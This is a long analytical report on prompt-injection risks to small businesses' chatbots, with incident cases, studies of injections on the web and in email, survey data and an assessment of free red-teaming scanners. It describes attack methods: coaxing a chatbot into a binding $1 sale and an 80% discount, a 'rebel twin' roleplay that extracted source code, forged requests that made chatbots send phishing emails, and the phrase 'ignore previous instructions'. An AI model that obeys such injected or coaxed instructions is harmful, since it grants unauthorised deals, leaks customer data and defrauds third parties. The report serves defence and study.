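The Chevrolet chatbot is better known for agreeing to sell a new Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar. According to the AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville* entry, the visitor first got the chatbot to agree with any statement, then made his offer. The chatbot accepted and called the deal legally binding. The Business Insider reporter thought it wasn't binding, and the dealership withdrew it. The dealership didn't lose a car, but it suffered some ridicule. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* adds that the dealership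 soon got rid of the chatbot, which came from a supplier, Fullpath.

A small British web shop came closer to losing money. Its owner described the case on a Reddit forum for legal advice, and the Ukrainian news site dev.ua quoted him. A customer persuaded the shop's chatbot to give a 25% discount and then raise it to 80%, and ordered £8,000 worth of goods. When the owner cancelled the order, the customer threatened to sue. Hinojosa adds in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law-journal post, that the customer reportedly worked on the chatbot for an hour and that it generated a coupon code, though it had no authority to give discounts. The account rests on one anonymous post by one side of the dispute, and it is unclear how the matter ended.

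Ordinary code can limit the damage here too. If the checkout accepts only discount codes that the owner has created, a code invented by the chatbot won't work. The owner still has to deal with a customer who thinks he was promised a discount.

Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024) is the case most often cited on who is liable for a chatbot's promises, though it involved a very large firm and no attack. The airline's chatbot told Moffatt that he could buy a normal ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, but Air Canada refused the claim. According to *Are you ready to back up your AI chatbot's promises?* (2024), the trip cost him C$1,630.36 and would have cost C$760 with the discount. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". The airline also argued that another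 part of its website stated the policy correctly. The tribunal rejected that defence too and ordered the airline to pay, WFTV reported.

Air Canada did offer bereavement fares, but its chatbot was wrong about when passengers could claim them, and Moffatt believed it. Fortune (2024) later described this as an "unauthorized discount", which makes the case sound much like the British one. But a customer who has spent an hour wearing a chatbot down will find it harder to argue that it misled him. A Canadian small-claims ruling also doesn't bind a British court.

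Moffatt's position is closer to that of a victim of indirect injection. If a planted review causes a shoe shop's chatbot to send a customer to a fraudulent refund page, that customer has asked an ordinary question and trusted the answer, as Moffatt did. It's hard to say how a court would respond if the shop argued that a criminal wrote the review, but blaming the chatbot looks like a poor defence.

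### Customer data and unauthorised actions

There seems to be no well-documented public case of an attacker using prompt injection to get customer records out of a small firm's chatbot. This is weak evidence of safety, because a successful attacker would have no reason to publicize the attack.

Security testers have used prompt injection to extract confidential data from chatbots. *Prompt Injection*, a blog post by Black Duck, a firm that sells software security, describes a chatbot that explained how it protected customer data. The tester used this explanation to write prompts that extracted records the chatbot should have withheld. In another engagement, Black Duck's auditor asked a chatbot to imagine a rebel twin that ignored the rules, compared the twin's answers with the normal refusals, and worked out prompts that produced source code and configuration details. The post names no clients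 and gives no success rates, so it shows that such leaks are possible but not how common they are.

Customer data can also leak through the supplier without any prompt injection. In August 2025 attackers used stolen access tokens from Drift, a website chat product sold by the American firm Salesloft, to copy data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts. An access token lets one program use an account in another without a password. No wording in a system prompt would have stopped the attack. Each customer's exposure depended on how much data it had allowed Drift to read.

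The best recent evidence on unauthorised actions also comes from tests. Inti De Ceukelaire, who works for the security company Intigriti, spent a few weekends testing customer-service chatbots and earned over $50,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes his clearest example. Many chatbots offer to email a copy of the conversation from the company's own support address, and some did not properly check who was asking. De Ceukelaire forged the sender's address on an email so that his request seemed to come from a real customer, and typed a simple instruction into the chat. The chatbot then wrote what was in effect a phishing message and sent it to someone else.

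Owners may not think of "email me this chat" as a tool. A phishing email from a shop's real address is more convincing than an imitation, and the shop's customers are the most likely to fall for it. None of the public cases found so far shows a criminal doing this to a small business. The size of the bounties suggests that the companies took it seriously.

### Injected instructions on the open web

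Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for the attacks themselves in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, the web archive that Kaya and colleagues also used. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions" and its variants, and found 27,860 matches. The researchers sorted and checked these by hand, because an article about prompt injection contains the same phrases as an attack. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 285 hosts, or roughly one host in 87,000.

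Site operators had put about 81% of these injections on their own sites. Many were meant to disrupt programs that copy web pages, and the most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. Only 220 came from comments and other user contributions, the category that would include a planted review. Khodayari and colleagues found another 3,312 injections through two search engines for internet-connected servers. Of the roughly 15,400 injections in the whole collection, just 13 were attempts to extract a system prompt or other secrets.

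To test how many injections could work, they took 100 different ones and had 13 models summarise the pages that contained them, presenting each page in four formats. The models obeyed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate rose to 3.9% when models received plain text, and to 8% for the smallest models. A model that receives the page's full code can often detect that someone hid the instruction, though some of the low rates came from pages too long for the model to process. Chatbot plugins usually strip a page down to its text, so the plain-text figure is more relevant for a shop. However, a successful injection often only made the model produce a page of random numbers instead of a summary, and the models had no tools to misuse.

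The search missed injections in other languages or in disguised wording, and anything behind a login. A site can also show its injection only to AI agents, which keeps it out of the archive. The true number is therefore higher, perhaps by a lot.

In April 2026 Google reported on its own scan of several editions of the archive. It searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model classify the matches, and had people check the results. Most matches were educational material. The real injections were mainly pranks, attempts to promote a business, and instructions to keep AI agents away. Few tried to steal data, and few were sophisticated. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish how many there were, so the increase could be dozens or thousands. Khodayari and colleagues found less change over time. Of the pages that the Internet Archive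 had also saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

Security companies have published shorter lists. Palo Alto Networks described 12 cases in March 2026, including pages with instructions for AI agents to buy running shoes or send $5,000 through PayPal. Its main example was a scam advertisement with 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. The company wrote that attackers are "actively" weaponising the technique, but it knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real ad-checking system. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists ten more. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* concluded from the Google and Forcepoint reports that the web is "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. These traps are still rare, at 285 hosts in 24.8 million.

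Ordinary businesses also plant instructions. In 60 days, Microsoft found more than 50 templates for hidden prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, according to PYMNTS's *How Hidden Prompts Are Influencing Enterprise AI Systems*. The prompts told the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. A small business could lose sales to a competitor that does this, even if no one tampers with the small business's own chatbot.

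### Injected instructions in email

An AI assistant that reads a business's inbox may encounter instructions hidden in emails. Microsoft (2026) searched the mail that passes through its security product for ASCII smuggling, in which the sender writes instructions in invisible characters that a model can read and a person can't. After Microsoft excluded the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters, the search found about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and over 1.3 million the next day. The number later peaked above 2.3 million a day.

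Microsoft examined a sample of the flagged mail and found that a fraudster offering business loans had put an invisible character in the middle of words such as "funding" to hide them from spam filters. The sample contained no instructions to an AI. Finance-themed senders like this one accounted for about 96% of the flagged mail. A company that counted the messages without reading them could have mistakenly reported millions of injection attacks a day.

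Prompt injections do appear in real email, but they mostly target AI security filters rather than assistants. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, state that almost all those seen by their employer, the email security firm Sublime, try to make an AI security filter classify a phishing message as harmless. A security specialist told IT Brew that he had seen "a few dozen" distinct cases of a similar trick in one week, and had not seen it work. If the message gets through, the small business is still the victim, but the harm comes from a member of staff clicking the link rather than from an assistant sending or deleting anything.

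### A loss estimate for one shop

Nobody has measured how often these attacks succeed against small businesses, so any estimate has to begin with guesses. This one uses the shoe shop again, with a chatbot that can look up orders but cannot send email, and code that does not check who is asking. The order is the same size as the British one, and the other amounts are assumed.

| Event | Assumptions | Cost to the shop |
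|---|---|---|
| Visitors use up the model credit | Monthly limit of £50, reached once | £50 |
| Chatbot gives 80% off, and the shop cancels | 10 hours of work at £25, plus £250 for legal advice | £500 |
| Chatbot gives 80% off, and the shop delivers | £8,000 order at list price; the goods cost the shop 60% of that | £3,200 |
| Attacker copies 300 customers' order details | 40 hours of work at £25, £3,000 for a specialist, and 100 lost customers worth £20 each | £6,000 |

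In the third row, the shop receives £1,600 for goods that cost it £4,800. Now suppose that in any year there is a 5% chance of the first event, a 2% chance of a false discount, and a 1% chance of a leak, and that the shop has to honour one false discount in four. The expected yearly loss in pounds is then

$$0.05 \times 50 + 0.02 \times (0.75 \times 500 + 0.25 \times 3200) + 0.01 \times 6000 = 86.$$

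If the three risks are independent, the shop loses nothing in about 92 years out of 100. If each risk is ten times as likely, the expected loss is £860 a year. The estimate leaves out fines and compensation, which after a serious leak could exceed everything in the table.

The leak accounts for £60 of the £86, and the shop can remove most of that £60 by making the code require the email address on the order. The total could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but the estimate still gives a fairly clear idea of what to fix first. Under the same assumptions, a chatbot with no order lookup would have an expected loss of £26.

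### Why incident counts are unreliable

Better incident data would replace the guesses, but owners often cannot see an attack. The dashboards of the plugins, for example, did not show forged messages. Owners who do notice an attack usually have no duty to report it. EU and UK data-protection law requires firms to report many leaks of personal data to a regulator, but it normally doesn't cover a false discount or a copied system prompt.

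The public cases are an unusual sample. The Chevrolet pranks are famous because the pranksters posted them, and the British discount is known because the owner wanted free legal advice. Someone who quietly collects delivery addresses doesn't post about it, and the owner doesn't know to ask for advice. A well-publicized event can also generate many reports, and the AI Incident Database holds eight about the one-dollar Tahoe.

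Other errors push the numbers up. Many published counts come from companies that sell protection, and the totals depend on what they choose to count. Palo Alto Networks grades severity by what the attacker wanted, so a hidden line on a web page telling an AI to delete its database is "critical" even if no program that reads the page has a database to delete. The number of attempts rated severe can therefore rise even when there are no victims, or when nobody has recorded how many there are.

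## What money, staff and skills do small businesses have for testing?

A business owner who cannot detect attacks on a chatbot could still test it for weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Testing takes money or spare time, someone who knows what to try, and often the cooperation of the supplier whose servers run the chatbot. Surveys of small firms cover security staff fairly well but include very little about chatbots.

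The best of these surveys is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The polling firm Ipsos questioned 2,112 randomly chosen businesses between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone, and spoke to the person most responsible for cyber security in each. Random selection matters because owners who already care about security are more likely to volunteer for a survey about it.

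### Who looks after security

| | Micro (1–9 staff) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has an outside firm that manages its cyber security | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |
| Has a formal policy on cyber security | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Gave staff security training in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Has formally reviewed the security risks from its direct suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |

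In micro firms, the person most responsible for security was usually the owner, the chief executive or another senior manager, and had an IT job in only 3% of cases. In firms with 10 to 49 staff, it was most often the office manager. In medium firms, only about a quarter of those who answered worked in IT.

Micro and large firms are about equally likely to use outside security providers, but those that don't probably have different reasons. DSIT suggests that large firms rely on their own specialists, while micro firms may be unable to afford a provider. Most small and medium-sized firms pay for outside help, often from a managed service provider (a company that runs their IT). In DSIT's interviews, organisations with small teams valued having someone monitor security outside working hours, and some said their provider had pushed them to do further checks.

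The first row is based on a question about whether the firm has "an outsourced provider that manages your cyber security". This includes a provider that updates laptops and filters email, even if it does not know about the chatbot on its client's website.

### Penetration tests

In a penetration test, a tester attacks a system with the owner's permission to find a way in. DSIT found that 13% of businesses had run one in the previous year, and 18% had carried out a vulnerability audit, a broader check for weak points. Among firms with 10 to 49 staff that had an audit, 47% left it entirely to outside contractors.

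The 13% mostly reflects very small firms. Micro businesses make up 81% of UK businesses with employees, and small ones another 16%, according to DSIT's technical report. Even if every medium and large firm had run a penetration test, about one in ten micro and small firms must also have reported running one.

That is a surprisingly high number for firms where the office manager is in charge of security. One possible reason is that interviewers read out "penetration testing" without explaining it, although the questionnaire gave them an explanation for "threat intelligence" in the same list. An owner whose IT provider runs an automatic scan every month might well say yes. The survey also did not ask what the testers had attacked, so nobody can tell whether any of these tests included a chatbot.

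### Checks on AI

DSIT asked about AI for the first time in this survey, and 31% of businesses were using it, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24% had "specific cyber security practices or processes" to manage its risks, or about 7% of all businesses. Another 38% said they "may" introduce some within a year, which DSIT describes as planning to do so. Most of the rest had no plans to.

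The questionnaire's definition of AI ranges from ChatGPT to tools that a firm develops itself, so a rule against pasting customer records into ChatGPT would count as a practice, and so would a month of test attacks on the firm's own chatbot. DSIT did not ask the question of the 45% of businesses that called AI irrelevant to them, though some of them may have an AI assistant in software they already use.

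Other surveys give higher figures, but they measure somewhat different things. The American insurer Nationwide commissioned a survey of small and mid-sized firms, and its main finding is the title of the release, *Businesses Are Using AI Faster Than They Are Managing Its Risks* (2026). Edelman Intelligence questioned owners online for about 20 minutes each in July 2026, according to the business website Under30CEO, which gives no sample size. In 2024, Edelman questioned 400 owners of firms with up to 50 employees and 400 owners of larger firms with up to 500 (Nationwide, 2024).

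RSM US surveyed 501 executives of mid-sized companies in January 2026 for *RSM's Cybersecurity Special Report Finds Middle Market Racing Into AI* (2026). Computing's *Cyber fraud and geopolitics reshaping global threat landscape, warns WEF* reports a sharp rise this year in the share of business leaders around the world who told the World Economic Forum that they assess the security of AI tools.

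| Survey | Result | What the question covers |
|---|---|---|
| DSIT | 24% of firms using or considering AI have security practices for it | Any AI tool, whether staff use it or the firm runs it |
| Nationwide, as reported by Under30CEO | 36% have a written AI policy, 27% have rules on what data staff may enter, 25% verify AI output before acting on it | Mainly staff using public AI tools |
| RSM US | 35% use a formal AI governance framework, 46% monitor AI performance | AI across the whole company, with no separate figure for applications it runs |
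| World Economic Forum, as reported by Computing | 37% assessed the security of AI tools in 2025, and more did in 2026 | AI tools in general |

The Nationwide figures cover uses such as a florist drafting a newsletter with ChatGPT. The main risks there are that the florist enters confidential information or believes a wrong answer, and a one-page policy helps with both. Such a policy doesn't protect a web shop whose chatbot reads reviews written by strangers, because a review may contain instructions that the chatbot follows.

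In Nationwide's 2024 survey, 71% of American small-business owners said they trained staff in cyber security at least once a year, according to Claims Journal (2024). The British figures are 14% for micro firms and 33% for small ones. American firms may train more, but a gap that wide probably also reflects who answers an online survey. Nationwide sells cyber insurance, so it benefits when owners worry about being unprepared, but its survey may make them look better prepared than they are.

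Survey wording also affects the figures. In 2024, 69% of the small-business owners said they had an incident response plan, and 28% said theirs was out of date. In 2026, 35% of small and mid-sized firms had a current plan. The lower figure does not necessarily mean that preparation got much worse, because it excludes outdated plans.

None of these surveys shows how many small businesses run an application that outsiders can write to, how many of those tested it before launch, or who did the testing. The closest evidence is from DSIT's interviews, in which a small firm in utilities or production said its only AI was a "very restricted" chatbot on its website, which it compared to talking to the website itself. The chatbot may be as restricted as the firm said, but restrictions of this kind often failed in the plugin study.

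### Money

According to DSIT's technical report, the questions about security spending were deleted before the 2020 survey, so this official series doesn't show what firms of each size spend. RSM US found that 81% of mid-sized companies planned to increase their security budgets, down from 91% a year earlier, but this doesn't show how much they would spend. Nationwide's release *Business Owners Shoulder Rising Costs to Protect Workers* (2026) reports that about one in ten American owners had cancelled or delayed buying insurance in the past year, which gives some idea of how tight money is. One small British health and social care firm told DSIT's interviewers that it could not simply find £18,000 for new computers.

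Many firms also have little financial reason to spend. The median British business that had suffered a breach or attack put the cost of its most disruptive one at £0. Among micro and small firms, only about one in twenty put it above £4,000. These figures are owners' estimates and cover only what they noticed. Most of the attacks were phishing emails.

The shoe shop's expected loss from its chatbot was £86 a year, based on rough assumptions. Even with free software, an afternoon of testing would cost more than the shop could expect to save in a year, because four hours of the owner's time at £25 an hour comes to £100. If the true expected loss is ten times as high, the shop should spend at most about 34 hours a year on testing, and less in practice because testing won't prevent every loss. A sensible owner might therefore do very little. Customers whose addresses leak might want him to do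 more, because he doesn't bear most of their losses.

### Security skill

A shop with £1,000 to spend on testing may still have nobody with the skills to spend it well. Finding a flaw like the one that let visitors forge conversations takes some technical knowledge. Someone then has to judge whether an odd reply is a harmless mistake or a leak, and decide what to change. An office manager can learn some of this, but may be worse off than before testing if they try ten well-known attacks, see the chatbot refuse them all and conclude that it is safe.

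The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) warns that it is hard for human expertise to keep pace with the adoption of AI. In the survey, 46% of small organisations said they lacked sufficient security expertise, compared with 29% of large ones (World Economic Forum, 2026). The true share among ordinary small firms is probably higher, because very few of them have a chief information security officer, while 316 of the 804 respondents held that post, according to the World Economic Forum's *Cyber Fraud Among Biggest Most Pervasive Global Threats*.

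Some of the smallest firms rely on family for advice. One micro-business owner told DSIT's interviewers that he had asked his grandchildren, who knew far more than he did but went "too deep" for him to follow. Security products that use AI have not made up for this lack of expertise so far. In 2025, 3.7% of small firms used AI for IT security, compared with 26.7% of large ones, according to OECD figures reported in *Large businesses are far more likely to use AI for cybersecurity* (Nordqvist, 2026). A firm could use AI for defence in this way without ever testing its own chatbot.

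### Authority over the supplier's system

Even if the shop's owner has the money and a skilled friend to test a hosted chatbot, the friend needs the supplier's permission to attack its servers. If the friend finds a problem, the shop can only complain to the supplier, switch off a feature or change suppliers.

DSIT's interviews include an example from ordinary business software. A medium-sized wholesale or retail firm, with at least 50 staff, was choosing a new system for its customer records. Before the purchase, the person responsible for security pointed out that the system did not support multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), but the firm bought it anyway. Understanding this problem required no expertise in AI.

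Large customers have more influence over suppliers. DSIT found that 41% of large businesses require their suppliers to hold a recognised security certificate, up from 21% a year earlier, while only 11% of businesses overall do. Small customers of the same suppliers also benefit from these requirements, but a shop using a WordPress plugin with no large customers is less likely to.

Owners have the least authority to test the products that require the least work from them. The owner of a no-code agent usually has the authority to test it but lacks the skill. A small software company that builds its own chatbot may have both but lack the time.

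### The security poverty line

Wendy Nather, an American security analyst, introduced the term "security poverty line" in the early 2010s for the minimum resources an organisation needs to protect itself effectively. She has since stressed that poor organisations lack not only money but also expertise and influence over their suppliers.

Her idea helps to explain why small amounts of help often achieve nothing. Some security work is the same for a firm of five as for a firm of five thousand. In both, somebody has to learn what a prompt injection is before the first test. A free tool saves money but doesn't remove that work. A list of 40 suspected flaws in a hosted chatbot is of little use to a shop if nobody there can tell which are real or make the supplier fix them.

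It also explains why firms below the line depend so much on other people's security. They can't spread the fixed costs over many systems, but a managed service provider can spread them over many clients, and a chatbot supplier over thousands. The term is a metaphor, though, with no agreed sum that a firm could compare with its budget. The line probably also differs by product. A shop may need to do almost nothing to be safe enough if its chatbot only answers questions about opening hours, but it could be well below the line if the chatbot issues refunds.

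### Neglect or delegation?

People in the security business often claim that small firms neglect security. The usual explanation is that these firms can't imagine why anyone would target them. Eva Velasquez, head of the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit, says in The Spokesman-Review's *4 in 5 small businesses had cyberscams last year* that this sometimes leads small firms to give security too little attention.

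DSIT's results only partly fit this. Seven in ten businesses said security was a high priority for their senior managers, but in a small firm the respondent is often the senior manager, and few people would admit in a government survey that they don't care about security. Among firms without cyber insurance, 39% had not known it existed, while only 13% said they didn't need it or saw no relevant risk. These firms seem more often unaware of what is available than convinced that they are safe.

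Many small firms delegate security. About two-thirds of those with 10 to 49 staff have an outside provider, and the chief executive of one small business told DSIT that its IT provider has "the final say". Many firms also rely on software vendors for security. When DSIT asked what part security plays in choosing software, the most common answer, at 38%, was that security isn't a major concern because the firm buys from established companies and feels protected.

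At least 53% of micro firms have neither a provider nor someone with an IT job in charge, since 44% have the former and 3% the latter. The weak point for firms with 10 to 49 staff is checking their suppliers. Of these firms, 64% have a provider and 22% have formally reviewed their suppliers' security, so at least 42% have delegated without such a review.

A business that delegates without checking can end up with nobody responsible for its chatbot. For example, a web designer installs the plugin, the IT provider looks after only the office computers, the plugin's supplier assumes the owner has read the settings page, and the owner assumes he is paying the IT provider to handle all of it. When chatbots in the plugin study failed because their owners' model credit had run out, apparently no provider noticed either.

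Researchers could test the two explanations by finding small firms with chatbots from the traces in their web pages, as the plugin study did, and asking each owner who is responsible for the chatbot's security. They could then ask the person or company named the same question. If the owner has delegated the work, the provider will agree that it is responsible, and its contract or work records will mention the chatbot. If the provider didn't know about the chatbot, the owner only assumed that the provider was handling its security.

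A second test is to report a real but minor flaw to each owner and see how the owner handles it. An owner who forwards the message to someone who fixes the flaw within a week has delegated successfully. Researchers could also compare firms with and without a provider on settings that the customer controls, such as the tools a chatbot may use. The firms would have to be of similar size and in the same trade, because those that pay for a provider probably already care more about security.

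Some owners will fit neither explanation. They have briefly considered the chatbot's risks, decided that it can't do much damage, and taken no further action. That may be the right decision for a chatbot with no tools and no access to customer data, but a survey would record the business as having no AI security practices and no plans for any.

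## Can a small business rely on free scanners?

An owner who isn't sure how much damage a chatbot can do could start with a free scanner. The scanner supplies the attacks, and some scanners come from large companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. A scanner is good at sending attacks but much worse at identifying which ones worked, and a business with no specialist would have trouble noticing its mistakes.

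### How a scanner works

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, examined four scanners and found the same basic design in all of them. With the shoe shop's chatbot as its target, a scanner would go through these steps:

1. It takes attack prompts from a stored list or has a language model (the attacker model) write them. A stored list gives the same attacks every time. An attacker model can work from a description of the shop, so it may ask for a refund instead of malware.
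2. It sends each prompt to the target, which can be the bare model or the whole chatbot, and saves the reply. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker model reads each reply and writes the next message until the attack succeeds or reaches a set limit.
3. The evaluator marks each attack as a success or a failure. A rule-based evaluator searches the reply for set words, such as the phrases that models use when they refuse. An LLM-based evaluator gives the attack and the reply to another model, with instructions on what counts as a success.
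4. The scanner reports an attack success rate for each type of attack, usually with the prompts and replies behind it.

A scanner's attack prompts determine what it tests. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of attacks, and concluded that these people's idea of risk tends to leave out who uses a system and for what. The prompts in garak, Nvidia's scanner, include some that try to make a model write malware or name software packages that don't exist. A shoe shop has more reason to worry that the model will reveal other customers' addresses or approve unauthorised refunds, and a general list of attacks is unlikely to cover the shop's refund policy.

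### Four free scanners

The table covers three of the scanners that Brokman and colleagues examined, plus Promptfoo, which they did not test. All four are free to download and use.

| Scanner | Owner | Setup and skill | Running cost | Testing a whole application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Nvidia | Python program for the command line; ready-made attacks | Model use by the target | Mainly for models; the user must configure a connection to an application |
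| PyRIT | Microsoft | Python toolkit; the user writes scripts and instructs the attacker and evaluator models | Model use by target, attacker and evaluator | Possible with the user's own code |
| Giskard | Giskard, which also sells a testing platform | Python library; attacks can follow a plain-language description of the application | Model use, as for PyRIT | Possible with the user's own code |
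| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Web form and a few typed commands | Free up to 10,000 requests a month, plus model use by the target | Built for it, including retrieval if the user plants test documents |

All four had a new release in September or October 2026, according to *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026). ("Red teaming" means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses.) Its publisher, Agent Security Index, is a small comparison site that also markets itself to vendors. The site also lists promptmap, the scanner by the developer who lost his system prompts to a stranger. Its purpose, testing one custom application for prompt injection, suits a small firm, but its code had not changed since December 2025.

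Using the three Python scanners takes a little programming skill. In 2024, Brokman and colleagues judged that PyRIT requires a lot of skill in writing prompts and suits teams that design their own tests. They found that garak had the most extensive collection of attacks but was hard to customise, while Giskard was easier to adapt and produced a report that was easy to read. PyRIT has since gone from version 0.2 to 1.1, so it may have become easier to use.

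Promptfoo comes closest to something a non-programmer could run. According to Promptfoo's *Getting started*, the user installs Node.js (software that runs JavaScript programs outside a browser) and types a command that opens a web form. There, the user enters what the application is for and how to reach it, and chooses which kinds of attack to include. A second command generates and sends several hundred attacks. The report grades the problems by severity and suggests fixes.

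A web designer could probably do this in an afternoon, but an office manager may well get stuck connecting the program to the chatbot. The program needs the web address that receives the chat messages and the format of each message, and a chat window shows neither.

Free scanners cost little to run. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of model use for one garak scan at between $14 and $15. Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* gives a free limit of 10,000 "probes", or requests to the target, a month. A scan of several hundred attacks fits easily within that limit, though multi-turn attacks use several probes each. Probes still count towards the limit when users pay for their own attacker model. A shop with a monthly spending cap on its chatbot should check how much is left before a large scan.

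OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo and would continue the open-source project, and its code page now describes it as part of OpenAI. Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI all make language models that their own scanners can test. A business that uses Promptfoo to choose between OpenAI's models and a competitor's is therefore relying on a tool that belongs to one of the sellers. There is no sign that any of the three companies has biased its scanner's results, and anyone can read the code.

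### Testing retrieval and tools

A standard scan enters its attacks where a customer would type, so it tests direct injection. Promptfoo can also write poisoned documents to test for planted reviews, but the user must add them to the chatbot's store of passages before the scan. The shoe shop would have to post fake reviews on a copy of its site and wait for the plugin to read the pages again. Promptfoo also has a test for indirect injection in which the user names the variable that holds untrusted text. Someone who built the application knows that name, but a business that uses a hosted chatbot usually can't see it.

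Tests of tools also need information that only the shop has. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* uses an online shop as its example. The owner enters a rule, such as no refunds outside the policy, and a request that would break it. The attacker model then generates messages meant to get the chatbot to agree. The guide warns that without proper configuration "your scan will miss vulnerabilities and produce unreliable results". It also claims that multi-turn attacks routinely add 70% to 90% more successes. If the company's own figure is roughly right, a scan that sends only single messages misses many successful attacks.

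A chatbot that replies "I've refunded your order" may have issued the refund or made it up, so the owner has to check the payment system. If the chatbot is connected to the live payment system, a scan can trigger real refunds, which is a good reason to scan a copy set up with invented customers.

Testing with invented customers also avoids a privacy problem. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* explains that the program contacts the target from the user's computer but may write attacks and grade replies on Promptfoo's servers. Remote grading sends the chatbot's replies to those servers, so a successful attack on the live shop could send a real customer's address to Promptfoo.

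### How often evaluators are wrong

In late 2024, Brokman and colleagues ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval against four models. CyberSecEval, a Meta scanner, mostly tests program code. They sent about 5,000 prompts and labelled over 1,000 replies by hand to check the scanners' evaluators. In the worst case, garak's error rate in detecting successful attacks was 37%. PyRIT and Giskard, which use LLM-based evaluators, were more reliable on average but also made mistakes.

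Some of the errors were glaring. One rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a reply stating that the model was willing to write unethical content. Another rule missed a successful attack because the reply lacked a colon. An LLM-based evaluator identified the harmful part of a reply that began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer, but still classified the whole reply as a refusal.

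The four scanners also gave the same model very different scores. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model past its restrictions, GPT-4o's attack success rate was 55% with garak, 49% with CyberSecEval, 9% with PyRIT and 8% with Giskard. The scores needn't match, because the scanners sent different attacks, but an owner who ran only one scanner could have been alarmed or relieved depending on which one they picked.

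Those models and scanner versions are now out of date. Erez and colleagues, from the same research group at Fujitsu, published a more careful study of garak in March 2026. They used 25 of its attack categories on three models from Mistral, Cohere and OpenAI, and collected about 23,000 replies. They then scored the same replies with garak's own evaluators, which are mostly rule-based, and with Grok 4.1, which was given a general description of what counts as a successful attack.

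The two evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories. They disagreed on more than half of replies in six categories, including 97% in the Misleading category. In those six, the reported success rate depends more on the evaluator than on the model under test.

To find out which evaluator was right, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, judge the replies in the 22 categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. Garak's evaluators agreed with it 72% of the time, and Grok did 89% of the time. Using Grok for everything added $5.25 to the cost of a scan, but $1.66 bought most of the improvement. Replacing every evaluator with Grok worked slightly worse than replacing 17, because simple rules did better in a few categories.

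"Accuracy" here means agreement with GPT-5.2, another language model, which can also be wrong. One of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. That is high enough to trust the gap between 72% and 89%, but not the exact figures.

Erez and colleagues also estimated that errors by the better of the two evaluators could move a reported success rate by up to 33 percentage points either way, so the true rate behind a reported 40% could be anywhere from 7% to 73%. This is a worst case, because they took the share of replies on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed and assumed that all the disagreements went in one direction. In practice some would cancel out, but the margin is still large.

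The averages may understate how well a free scanner would work for a shop, however. Garak's own evaluators did worst in Misleading, where they matched GPT-5.2 on 2% of replies, and in malware generation, at 21%. In Latent Injection, which hides instructions inside longer texts and is the closest category to a planted review, they matched it on 89%, almost as often as Grok did. This is probably because such attacks try to make the model print a set phrase, which a simple rule can find. A shop can use the same method by adding an invented customer with an unusual name to its test database. A text search for that name in other users' chats would then detect a leak.

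Neither study tested Promptfoo's evaluator. According to Promptfoo's *Preventing False Positives*, the evaluator is a language model, GPT-5 by default, and its accuracy depends on how thoroughly the user describes the application. Promptfoo gives "This is a company chatbot for employees" as an example of a description that is too vague. Without details about who the user is and what that user may see, the evaluator can't distinguish a leaked address from a customer's own. Users can review and correct the verdicts by hand.

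### An independent check

Both scanner studies come from Fujitsu, so a check by other researchers is useful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight evaluators of the kinds that scanners use, though it does not test complete scanners. The researchers attacked two older Llama models, and one researcher labelled 1,040 of the replies by hand. She judged that 48 attacks had succeeded and 992 had failed. The table shows four of the evaluators.

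| Evaluator | Successes found, of 48 | Failures wrongly flagged, of 992 | Share of flagged replies that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 40% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 31% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 78% |

OpenAI Moderation, a filter for harmful content, did badly here partly because it checked the reply without the request. It flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, and it has no category for misinformation, which many of the attacks were meant to produce. The best of the eight evaluators was a language model with explicit criteria for a yes-or-no decision.

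Some of the disagreement is about how to define harm. One model, when asked for fake news, wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as a joke. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 research papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. The labels in their own experiment reflect one person's judgement.

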